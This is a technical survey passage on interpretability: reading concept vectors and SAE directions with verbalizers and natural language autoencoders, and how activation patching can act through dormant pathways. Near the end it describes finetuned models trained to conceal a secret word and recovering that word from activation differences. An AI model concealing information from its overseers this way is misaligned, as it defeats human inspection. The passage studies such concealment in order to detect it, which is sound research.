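
The new verbalizer reads every real activation exactly as before, but by choosing $c$ and the token we can make it read the isolated direction as almost anything. Nothing about the model under study determines $c$. In practice it depends on the verbalizer's training, including chance factors such as its random initial weights. The check suggested by Hooker and Mentch's simulations should work here too. We can train several verbalizers that read real activations equally well and see whether they give the same reading of the isolated direction. A shared reading could still be wrong, since the verbalizers could share a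 bias, but different readings would be a good reason to ignore them.

### The contrast set is already a baseline

An applicant's age is a number on a form, whatever we compare it with. A concept vector exists only relative to its contrast set, the prompts without the concept. Let $m_+$ be the average activation with the concept, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ the averages for two possible contrast sets. The two concept vectors are $v_1 = m_+ - m_1$ and $v_2 = m_+ - m_2$, so

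$$v_2 - v_1 = m_1 - m_2$$

When two directions for a concept are made by subtracting different averages, the difference between them doesn't depend on the concept. Suppose, ignoring what all activations share, that the average activation for "cat" is 3 on an "animal" axis and 2 on a "feline" axis. The average is (0, 0) for random words and (3, 0) for other animals. Subtracting the average for random words gives (3, 2), and a reader that ranks concepts by the size of their components will put "animal" first. Subtracting the average for other animals gives (0, 2), and the same reader will output only "feline". Neither result is wrong, because each describes how "cat" differs from a different group. Similarly, the explanation of a 74-year-old man's predicted risk of death changed with the group he was compared to.

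The choice of particular words matters less if both sets are large random samples from the same vocabulary. The distance between two averages of $n$ words each is about $\sqrt{2/n}$ times the typical distance of one word's activation from the mean. Lindsey's introspection experiments use 100 baseline words, which makes this about 14%, enough to turn a typical concept vector by roughly 8°. A larger sample would not remove the difference between a contrast with "other words" and one with "other animals", so a reading of a concept vector should come with a description of its contrast set.

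Reading a concept vector alone also mixes two different baselines. Since $m_- + v = m_+$, the vector leads from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it, but a reader given only $v$ in effect starts from zero. Calculating $g(m_+) - g(m_-)$ would use $m_-$ as the baseline throughout. Mayne and colleagues' proposal to run the SAE on positive and negative activations separately has this form, although they proposed it for a different reason. For an affine reader, $g(v)$ and $g(m_+) - g(m_-)$ differ only by the reader's constant term.

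### No agreed features to hold fixed

Janzing and colleagues' argument also relied on the inputs being separate numbers, so that we can change the number for age without changing the one for blood pressure. An activation has separate coordinates, but these usually don't correspond to concepts, and there is no agreed list of features to use instead.

This makes it unclear what "the same activation without $v$" means. For example, the features $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v = (0, 1)$ overlap, and the activation $h = 2u + v$ is $(1.2, 2.6)$. If we remove $v$ and hold the amount of $u$ fixed, we get $(1.2, 1.6)$. If we remove everything along $v$ and hold the perpendicular axis fixed, as in the formula for $g_{\text{int}}$, we get $(1.2, 0)$. The second method also removes most of $u$, but the first requires us to know that $u$ is a feature.

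An SAE supplies a list of features, but fitting a dictionary to activations doesn't show that the model computes with those features. In a discussion of this problem prompted by the LessWrong post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a reader suggested that structure in the activations should be detectable without looking at later layers. The reply was that the structure may be there without the model using it. This objection doesn't prove that relying on activations alone fails, and the post's side of the discussion agrees that it is "not a knockdown argument".

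The choice of axes also determines whether mixing parts of different activations gives realistic results. Grant and colleagues prove that replacing any selection of coordinates in one natural activation with those of another always gives a natural activation only if every combination of the coordinates' values occurs. A convex region of natural activations, meaning one without dents or holes, meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. A disc of radius $r$ does not meet it, because combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. A box tilted relative to the axes also fails. So even an interventional baseline made entirely from real activations will generally produce activations off the manifold.

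### A patch through a dormant pathway

The best-known case of a misleading direction comes from *activation patching*. Researchers run a model on one input, store an activation, and insert it while the model processes a different input. If the output changes to match the first input, they conclude that the activation carried the relevant information. *Subspace patching* does this for one direction at a time. To patch from input A into input B along a direction $\hat v$, we replace B's amount of the direction with A's and keep the rest of B:

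$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (\hat v\cdot h_A - \hat v\cdot h_B)\,\hat v$$

This is one term of the interventional average above. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as expected even if the model doesn't ordinarily use the direction. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

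$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The third unit does the copying. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it *disconnected*. They call the second *dormant* because it would affect the output if it were active, but it is always 0. The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ combines the first two units. The activation's component along this direction varies with the input because the first unit does. Patching that component spreads the change over both units, which activates the second.

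| Patch from input 5 into input 1 | Hidden units | Output | Distance from the nearest natural activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Along the third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 2.8 |
| Along the sum of the first two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.4 |

Both patches produce the output for an input of 5. Neither gives a natural activation, since those all have the form $(x, 0, x)$, but the misleading patch comes slightly closer, by distances that the paper does not report. An isolated reading does no better at telling the two directions apart. Applying the network's output weights to each direction alone gives 1 for the third unit and 1.41 for the misleading direction.

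Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone. The model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier research had found that the model tracks which position the repeated name occupies, and that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little to this task. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction both in that block's hidden activations and in the residual stream after the same layer. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the intended effect on the output.

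They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. This preference averages a score difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A 100% reduction leaves no preference on average, and a larger one makes the model favour the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
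| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP block has 3,072 hidden activations and reduces them to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output. Most of the effect of the direction found in the MLP block comes from the part of it that lies in those dimensions. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the correct answer, which is hard to explain if the block carries the position of the name. Every dimension of the residual stream affects at least one later layer, so for that column Makelov and colleagues counted part of the direction as disconnected if it doesn't affect any of three attention heads known to matter for the task. Removing that part made little difference.

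The MLP result could also mean that the block contains two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definition of the true explanation, but they think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. Because the search also succeeds with random weights, finding a direction in the trained block is weak evidence that training put anything there.

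In their toy network, rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the misleading direction the one that copies the input, while two other directions become the disconnected and dormant pair. Whether a direction is misleading therefore depends on which units we treat as real. For language models, Makelov and colleagues rely on the boundaries between attention heads and MLP blocks, which seem to do different kinds of work, but there are no such boundaries inside the residual stream.

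The paper recommends searching for directions in the residual stream and checking them by other means as well. Most concept vectors already come from the residual stream, and researchers calculate them by subtraction instead of optimising their effect. They should therefore be less prone to this particular problem, though the paper doesn't test them.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions are not illusory. They argue that a network's natural activations can vary in dimensions that the next layer ignores, and that a direction describing this variation may well have a large component in those dimensions. The direction isn't a false explanation just because it loses much of its effect when we remove that component.

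They try to prove the point with the three-unit network. The part of the third unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 along this part raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. The test would therefore reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct.

This calculation depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. Wu and colleagues note that the original implementation rescales it to length 1, and say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. In this network, rescaling has the opposite effect, because the output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$ and a patch along the rescaled part copies exactly this quantity, giving an output of 5. But the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because its detectable part lies along the same line. This network outputs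 a single number, so it is too simple to show whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP block outputs 768 numbers, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The 46.7% measures a change in scores, which can be large in relative terms without affecting the answer. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for it drops by about half. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that circuits often have several components with the same role and that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

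Makelov and colleagues also ran experiments on facts, in which a patch made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to return the answer from the other prompt, and that it probably wouldn't work for any other facts. This criticism seems right, but it doesn't affect the experiment with names, which used separate test sentences with new names and templates.

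The two groups agree on most of the results. Wu and colleagues' own search changed the answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block, close to the original figures of 74.8% and 4.2%. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The remaining disagreement is largely about what a successful patch is evidence of. The patch along the dormant unit supports the claim that the model can respond to the direction in this way, but not the claim that it does so when it reads an ordinary sentence.

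### How often interventions leave the natural range

Grant and colleagues measured how realistic activations in Llama models are after three common procedures: adding a difference of means, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and patching with a version of DAS. They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the *earth mover's distance*, the average distance one would have to move the points of one set to match the other. For every procedure, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

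They distinguish harmless changes from pernicious ones and don't conclude that the methods are invalid. A change $\delta$ is harmless to a layer with weights $W$ if $W\delta = 0$, because then $W(h + \delta) = Wh$. Other changes may also be harmless, for example if later layers use only the sign of a number and the sign stays the same. They call a change pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive for natural inputs and so undermines the claim the experiment was meant to support. Whether a change is harmless or pernicious therefore depends on the claim.

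Such a pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number representing the context to their circuit of three ReLU units. After the intervention, the circuit outputs the expected class, A, when this number is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1 it outputs C, which natural inputs never produce at those context values. Someone who tested only low values would conclude that the intervention worked. Readings of isolated directions seem especially vulnerable to this problem, since a reader often receives the direction in just one prompt.

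Their remedy is an extra training objective for DAS. Suppose a patch should produce an activation that represents particular values of two variables. The objective penalises the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations with those values. That average is a conditional baseline, as described above, so the penalty moves an interventional patch closer to it.

Adding a small penalty made the altered activations in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model more natural without reducing accuracy. On an artificial task, using the new objective alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The benefit was clearer when Grant and colleagues trained on some classes and tested on others. The less natural the altered activations had been in training, the worse the method transferred, and this relationship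 explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. They warn that a smaller distance reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

### Testing detectors against planted pathways

Grant and colleagues left open how to recognise a pernicious change. Nadaf (2026) turned their distinction between harmless and pernicious changes into a rule in *reward-lens*, software for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The software calculates the Mahalanobis distance of each patched activation from natural ones. If the distance is large, it labels the patch harmless when the effect on the score is small and pernicious when the effect is large.

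This rule is easy to apply, but a patch that carries a real concept is supposed to have a large effect. The rule would label such a patch pernicious if it was far from the natural activations. It would also fail to flag any misleading patch close to them.

To find out which detectors work, we need cases where we know the right answer. The hidden pathways that Liu and Chen planted in four language models provide this. Each planted unit computes

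$$\text{ReLU}(u\cdot x - b), \qquad b > \max_{\text{prompts}}\, u\cdot x$$

where $x$ is the input to an MLP block and $u$ is a chosen direction. The threshold $b$ is above the highest value on any prompt in the test set, so the unit outputs 0 on all of them and the model behaves as before. An intervention can push $u\cdot x$ past the threshold. Liu and Chen then repeat the intervention with the planted units switched off. If the answer changes back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on pronouns and subject–verb agreement.

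Liu and Chen scored each detector by how often it ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. The distance to the nearest natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on pronouns, and never above 0.62 on either task. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model, the task and the kind of pathway. Their own detector, which holds later neurons within their natural range, scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when single neurons left that range. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, its scores in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. They did not test Nadaf's exact rule, but these results give little reason to trust the distance it starts from.

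Liu and Chen suggest that wrong-mechanism successes may be closer to natural activations because a small push can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Their explanation depends partly on how strong they made the pathways. A naturally occurring pathway could be weaker, so the scores show that distance from natural activations can fail badly at identifying these successes, but not that it always will.

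Directions optimised with DAS can succeed mainly through the planted pathways. When these pathways were visible in single neurons, 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task came mainly through them. On subject–verb agreement, where the natural signal is stronger, the figure was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A high success rate for an optimised direction is therefore poor evidence about how the model normally works.

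Optimisation is one cause, and the strength of the intervention appears to be another. Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the original models, where it could not have learned to exploit the planted pathways, and then applied the directions it found at up to four times the usual strength. In the Pythia models, 39–63% of the successes on pronouns still came mainly through pathways visible in single neurons. Rescaling an isolated direction to the length of a whole activation can involve an even larger change, so this result is relevant to concept vectors too, although the experiment kept the rest of the activation.

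In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of pathway-dominated successes on pronouns from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the model's genuine signal, the share remained between 92% and 100% even with the penalty, so the penalty helped only when DAS could use that signal.

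### Machinery that ordinary text leaves idle

Testing a model with activations that it doesn't normally produce can also be justified. The planted units are part of the modified model, so activating them shows something true about what that model can do, which experiments on the original prompts would never reveal. Wu and colleagues therefore say that a well-supported example of Makelov and colleagues' effect would be evidence of "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Grant and colleagues add that researchers may want to change an activation in a direction that supposedly has no effect, to check that it has none.

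Whether a pathway counts as dormant also depends on the prompts tested. Makelov and colleagues showed that a pathway was nearly inactive for sentences about two people and a gift, and Liu and Chen's thresholds depend on a few thousand sentences made from templates. Other text might activate the same pathway. If a model behaved badly only after a rare phrase, the components responsible might be inactive on every prompt a researcher tried, and an unnatural activation could be the quickest way to find them.

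For some purposes, such as editing a model, it doesn't matter whether the pathway is ever active on its own. Makelov and colleagues show that a known method for editing facts can work by activating a dormant pathway in an MLP block, which helps explain why it succeeds even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

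An off-manifold test is relevant to only one of the three claims about a reading, that the model uses the direction. Even then, it tests only a weak version of the claim, that the model would respond in a certain way if the direction ever occurred as it does in the test. To show that the model uses the direction on ordinary text, we would have to find natural inputs that activate the same pathway and show that the output depends on it for those inputs. The test provides no evidence that the direction carries information, because that depends on how the amount of the direction varies across real inputs.

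Even the weak version requires the model itself to respond. When a separate verbalizer reads an isolated direction, any normally inactive mechanisms that the unusual input activates belong to the verbalizer. The reading then supports only the claim that the verbalizer associates this direction with this word.

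## What do language models say when given only a direction?

Language models turn vectors into text at every step, so we can also use them to read directions. We put a direction in place of the model's representation of a word, ask what the word means, and treat the answer as a reading of the direction. Some researchers use an ordinary model, while others first train the model to read isolated directions or whole activations. This choice has a large effect on the results.

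### Prompting an ordinary model

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe the general procedure:

1. Run a model on a source text and record the activation at one layer and position.
2. If necessary, transform it, for example with a matrix that maps it into another model's activation space.
3. Run a model on a second prompt, up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the activation at one position in the second prompt with the recorded one, and let the model continue.

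To read an isolated direction, we skip the first step and insert the direction itself. The second prompt determines the kind of reading we get. We can use the pattern "word → word" to prompt the model to repeat the vector as a token, or "The capital of X is" to prompt it for a fact about the vector. The logit lens is a special case in which the vector goes straight to the last layer, so no further computation takes place.

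The extra computation makes Patchscopes more expressive than the logit lens, but it can also add information. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the vector may not have contained everything in the reading. If the vector carries only the identity of a country, the model can still supply the capital from what it learned in training. The source text can't add anything further, because the second prompt doesn't include it.

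In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) use the same idea to get whole sentences. In their main setup, Llama 2 70B receives a message made of five placeholder tokens, followed by the start of a reply that introduces a summary of the message. At layer 3, they replace the activation at all five positions with the vector they want to read.

The model often keeps writing after it has described the vector. From a vector for Mount Everest, it might write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, and the last few words could come from the first two rather than from the vector. SelfIE therefore gives each token $t_i$ a relevancy score:

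$$R_i = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, v) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

Here $I$ is the prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the text written so far, and $v$ is the inserted vector. The second probability comes from a run with the original placeholder. After "a popular tourist", the word "attraction" is likely with or without the vector, so its score is close to zero. A high score means inserting the vector made the word more likely. This is evidence that the reader associates the vector with the word, but not that the original model uses the vector that way.

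Both papers evaluated the method on whole activations. In one test of SelfIE, the model received the activation from the last mention of an object in a text game and had to choose between two possible states of the object, such as open or closed. It chose correctly 60–80% of the time, depending on the layer, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

### Self-explanation of SAE features

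In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) applied the method to isolated directions. They asked Gemma 2B what the word "X" means and supplied the beginning of the answer. At layer 2, they replaced the activation at each "X" with the decoder direction of an SAE feature, multiplied by a constant called the *scale*.

The model's definitions depended heavily on the scale. They were contradictory when it was too low and vague when it was too high. One vague definition described "X" as a word or phrase that refers to something specific, which would fairly describe any placeholder in a question about a word's meaning and contains nothing about the feature.

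The architecture suggests why the scale matters. After the insertion, each attention and MLP block adds its own update $u_j$ at the placeholder's position, so $m$ updates later the vector there is

$$s\,\hat v + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_m$$

where $s$ is the scale and $\hat v$ is the direction at length 1. Each block normalises its input first, so the first update is the same for a scale of 5 as for a scale of 100. Suppose the updates add up to a vector of length 30, perpendicular to the direction. At a scale of 5, the cosine similarity between the result and the direction is only 0.16, whereas at 100 it is 0.96. A weak direction is therefore soon lost among the updates. This doesn't explain the vague answers at high scales, where the direction reaches later layers almost unchanged.

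Kharlapenko and colleagues tried two measures for choosing the scale automatically. The first is the similarity, at layer 16, between the SAE direction and the activation at the end of the prompt. It should be higher if the model has picked up the direction, but it keeps rising after the definitions have become vague. The second is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the first word of the answer, which often has a local minimum at scales of 30 to 50. Choosing the scale by a weighted difference of the two was more reliable than using either alone.

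Another problem is that the prompt assumes the direction has a meaning that a definition can express. One feature was active on words beginning with "Char", but the model's definitions included a gift and something charming, presumably because it completed the word as "charity" or "charming". Asking the model to repeat "X" four times instead worked better for such features, but when this prompt failed, the model usually output a space or the word "repeat", which it probably copied from the prompt.

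To test the method more widely, Kharlapenko and colleagues took half the features of an SAE at layer 6 and generated 32 definitions of each, at scales from 0 to 200. They compared the definitions with labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features. A language model had written each label by looking for a pattern in the texts where the feature was most active. After they filtered out cases where the similarity measure stayed low, another language model judged that the definitions agreed with the labels for about half the features.

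The definition was sometimes correct even when the judge found that it disagreed with the label. Kharlapenko and colleagues checked 100 of these disagreements by hand. By their stricter criteria, only the definition was correct in 20 cases, only the label in 21, and both in 29. The labels were a weak standard because GPT-3.5 had written them from just a few examples. Still, an ordinary model can clearly get something relevant from many isolated directions if someone finds a suitable scale.

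### Training a reader on isolated directions

An obvious improvement is to train the model for the task. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted SAE directions from Llama-3.1-8B at the embedding layer of another copy of the model and trained the copy to output each feature's Neuronpedia label. They tested the copy on 1,550 features that were not in its training data.

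One measure checks a description against real activations. A separate language model reads only the description and predicts how far the activation at each token of a text extends along the direction. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, multiplied by 100.

| Reader | SAE directions | Whole activations | Differences between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
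| Trained Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| SelfIE, best of five scales | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Neuronpedia's label for the feature itself | 43.3 | – | – |

This measure tests whether the description predicts variation across many real activations, so it bears on the claim that a direction carries information. Training improved the readings of all three kinds of vector, although the training data contained only SAE directions. The trained Llama also did much better than simply copying the label of the most similar training feature, so it had learned more than a lookup table.

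Qwen came within five points of Llama on SAE directions but scored less than half as much on whole activations, so a reader model can learn to handle one kind of vector well without learning to read the activation space in general. Qwen has a different activation space from Llama, so it needed an extra matrix to translate Llama's vectors into its own. Li and colleagues found that the matrix's starting point matters a lot. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6 on whole activations with a random starting point, and 33.8 when they first trained the matrix to match the two models' activations.

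Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also train on SAE directions, but they add the direction to existing activations instead of replacing them:

$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar n\,\hat v$$

Here $h_s$ is the activation at position $s$ in part of a fixed prompt, $\bar n$ is the average length of the activations in that part, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.2. They insert the direction at the layer it comes from and train only the layers after it.

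If the direction is perpendicular to the activation, this turns the activation by only about 11°. The direction is isolated from the texts in which the feature is normally active, but the verbalizer still receives a fairly ordinary activation. After training, it seems to matter little how ordinary the activation is. When Meng and colleagues trained and tested with $\alpha = 1$, which turns the activation by about 45°, the results were almost the same. They became much worse only when $\alpha$ was as low as 0.01.

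### Agreement with reference labels

Meng and colleagues trained verbalizers from three sizes of Gemma 3 and had a language model judge whether the verbalizers' descriptions of unseen features agreed with Neuronpedia's labels. The table shows the share of descriptions that agreed after training on 12,000 examples, for 1,000 randomly sampled features with especially reliable labels.

| Depth of the direction in the network | 1B model | 4B model | 27B model |
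|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | 14.6% | 35.2% | 49.2% |
| About half | 17.1% | 30.4% | 39.6% |
| About two-thirds | 8.6% | 20.6% | 37.1% |
| About 85% | 4.2% | 10.0% | 20.2% |

The best verbalizer, trained on 48,000 examples from layer 16 of the 27B model, agreed with 56.1% of the labels for these features. It agreed with 52.3% on a random sample with a looser standard for labels, and 80.5% on 200 features from early in the SAE's dictionary, which the SAE's training prioritizes. Without training, the same model agreed with at most 2.5% of labels on any of the three sets. Training on 1,500 examples raised this to between 36% and 74%.

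The untrained result, which looks much worse than self-explanation's agreement of about half, comes from a very different test. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 32 scales for each feature and used a prompt designed for an ordinary model, while Meng and colleagues used one scale and one prompt.

Low agreement in late layers may have causes other than late directions being harder to interpret. Meng and colleagues note that a direction inserted late passes through fewer layers before the output. They train only those layers, so the verbalizer also has less capacity to learn. Each configuration also uses a different SAE, so some sets of features may be harder to interpret than others. Unlike the verbalizer, the logit lens in Llama gives coherent readings mostly in the last layers.

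A more basic limitation is that Meng and colleagues train their verbalizer on labels derived from activating texts, the kind of explanation they criticise as superficial. These labels are roughly conditional readings, so a verbalizer could agree with a label and still misdescribe the direction. Reference agreement therefore measures how well the verbalizer predicts a conditional label from the direction alone. Predicting labels this way is useful because it avoids searching a large collection of text for every feature, but agreement can't show that the direction is a better source than the texts.

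In a few published examples, the verbalizer's description was more precise than the label. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer produced "forever", the word on which the feature is consistently most active. These examples were selected, so they show only that the verbalizer doesn't always reproduce the style of its training labels.

### Combined and reversed directions

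If a verbalizer reads directions rather than recognising them one by one, it should also be able to describe combinations. Meng and colleagues added two directions at once, each at half the usual strength. Features for deadlines and fatigue gave "deadlines and exhaustion", and features for coffee and love gave "love of coffee". They report examples like these but no success rate.

Meng and colleagues also inserted directions with the opposite sign. This would reverse the token ranking of a linear reader like the logit lens without normalisation, putting the concept last. The verbalizer instead stayed on a related topic. Reversing a feature described as "lessons learned" gave "lesson plan", and reversing one for "recent events" gave "dates and years". They think the verbalizer has learned how reversing a direction changes its meaning, because pairs of features with similar descriptions changed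 in the same way.

A less favourable explanation is that the verbalizer identifies the topic of a direction but can't interpret its sign. SAE features never have negative activations, so a reversed direction is outside the verbalizer's training distribution. Concept vectors, however, can contain large negative amounts of some features. If the verbalizer maps a negative amount to a related topic, the description could name something that the vector removes.

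### Natural language autoencoders

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train together without labels. They replace the embedding of a placeholder in the verbalizer's prompt with an activation at a fixed scale. The verbalizer then writes a description in several short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned affine map converts its final activation into an estimate of the original one.

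The two models learn to minimise the reconstruction error

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{h \sim \mathcal H}\;\mathbb E_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\,\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$$

where $AV$ is the verbalizer, $AR$ is the reconstructor, $z$ is the description, and $\mathcal H$ is the distribution of activations that the model produces on ordinary text. All activations have length 1 for this purpose. The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

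Nothing in this loss requires the descriptions to be readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training the verbalizer on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text that produced each activation. They measure progress by the share of variance that the reconstruction explains,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h - \mu\rVert^2}$$

which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the mean activation $\mu$, and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect. It is typically 0.3–0.4 after this first stage and 0.6–0.8 after reinforcement learning.

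Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions are also sensitive to the scale of the inserted vector. They recommend a scale near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer in question, which is much larger than a typical embedding. They hypothesize that a large vector passes through the early layers nearly unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it, which fits the calculation for self-explanation above.

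The loss is computed only on whole activations, so it doesn't directly constrain how the verbalizer responds to an isolated direction. We still have some reason to expect a sensible response, because the reconstructor can store the mean in the constant of its affine map. The description then only has to convey how an activation differs from the mean, and a concept vector is a similar kind of difference. Whether the verbalizer can read that difference without the mean depends on its internal computations, which the loss doesn't determine.

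### SAE directions in a natural language autoencoder

In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) describe giving SAE directions from Gemma 3 27B to the NLA's verbalizer without modifying it. Some of the descriptions were reasonable and matched the texts that most strongly activated the feature. They call the experiment "super unscientific", give no success rate, and say they have no idea why it sometimes works.

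They also tried to use the NLA to score existing labels. In one method, the reconstructor turned a feature's label into a vector, which they compared with the SAE direction by cosine similarity. The scores were almost always very bad. Lin and Chanin suspect a conceptual error in the method, and the geometry suggests what it might be. The reconstructor learned to output whole activations, which include the mean, while an SAE direction does not. Suppose it returned a perfect activation, with a mean of length 8 and 3 units of a perpendicular concept direction. The cosine similarity with the direction would still be only

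$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{8^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.35$$

and any other active features would lower it further. The label is also much shorter than the descriptions on which the reconstructor was trained.

Subtracting the reconstruction of a neutral description should help, because the mean would cancel. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already use such differences for steering, though not to score labels. They took the description of an activation from a poem in which Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", and edited the description to refer to a mouse. Steering with the difference between the two reconstructions changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

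Two other scoring methods worked better, both of which compared the label's text with the verbalizer's description. Using only the last paragraph of the description, which concerned the token itself, helped slightly. The first two paragraphs concerned the wider context, which an isolated direction does not have, so they may mostly reflect the format that the verbalizer learned from whole activations.

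### Activation arithmetic

Blasi Núñez and colleagues offer a more systematic test of NLAs on vectors that they were not trained on. They used word analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They ran a fixed prompt with each word, recorded the activations, and gave the verbalizer the combination

$$h_{\text{king}} + h_{\text{woman}} - h_{\text{man}}$$

The description should then mention "queen". The test covered 30,176 combinations of word pairs, including family relations, capitals, grammar and other subjects, and used NLAs for four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

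At the position of the word itself, 80–87% of descriptions named the target, depending on the model. They almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The two added words appeared more often, one in 27–34% of descriptions and the other in 45–78%, so the verbalizer might have detected an added word and produced a related one. Two checks make this unlikely. Descriptions that mentioned neither added word named the target even more often (91–95%). And when the activation for the third word ("woman" in this example) never led to the target by itself, the combination still did 77–82% of the time.

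This is good evidence that NLAs can read sums of activations, but those sums are quite different from isolated directions. Write each activation as $h_i = m + c_i$, where $m$ is everything that the activations share, including the mean and the effect of the fixed prompt. Then

$$h_2 + h_3 - h_1 = m + (c_2 + c_3 - c_1), \qquad h_2 - h_1 = c_2 - c_1$$

The coefficients in the combination add up to 1, so it contains $m$ once, as an ordinary activation does. In a plain difference, they add up to 0 and $m$ cancels. If the analogy holds well in activation space, the combination is also close to the ordinary activation for "queen". The verbalizer may therefore have received an input fairly similar to its training data.

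Blasi Núñez and colleagues begin with plain differences. They say that if verbalization respects arithmetic, "king" minus "man" should give much the same description as "queen" minus "woman". They rearrange this into the combination above and test only that. The two tests would be equivalent for a linear reader but are not for a verbalizer, because it may depend on $m$ being present. The experiment therefore does not show how well an NLA would read "king" minus "man" alone.

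### Differences between two models

The same study's experiments on finetuned models do use plain differences, so they are more relevant to isolated directions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran an original model and a finetuned version on the same neutral prompts, subtracted the activations at each position, and gave the difference to the original model's NLA. Each of the 20 finetuned versions had learned to conceal a different secret word.

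The NLA's descriptions included the secret word for most of these versions, but only at some positions. The best positions were before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers around it. The difference there is the same for every message, so the word tended to appear either for almost all prompts or for almost none. Within the user's message, the rates were more even but mostly below 30%, even though a success required the word in only one of four descriptions.

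These rates are much lower than those for analogies, as expected if the verbalizer depends on the shared component. But the differences may also contain a weaker signal, which could lower the rates too. For Qwen2.5-7B, the typical length of a difference on neutral prompts was only about 0.3 times an activation's usual distance from the mean. The NLA rescales every vector to the same length, which greatly enlarges such a difference and any noise in it. Adding a typical activation back before the reading would help separate the two explanations, but the study didn't include this test.

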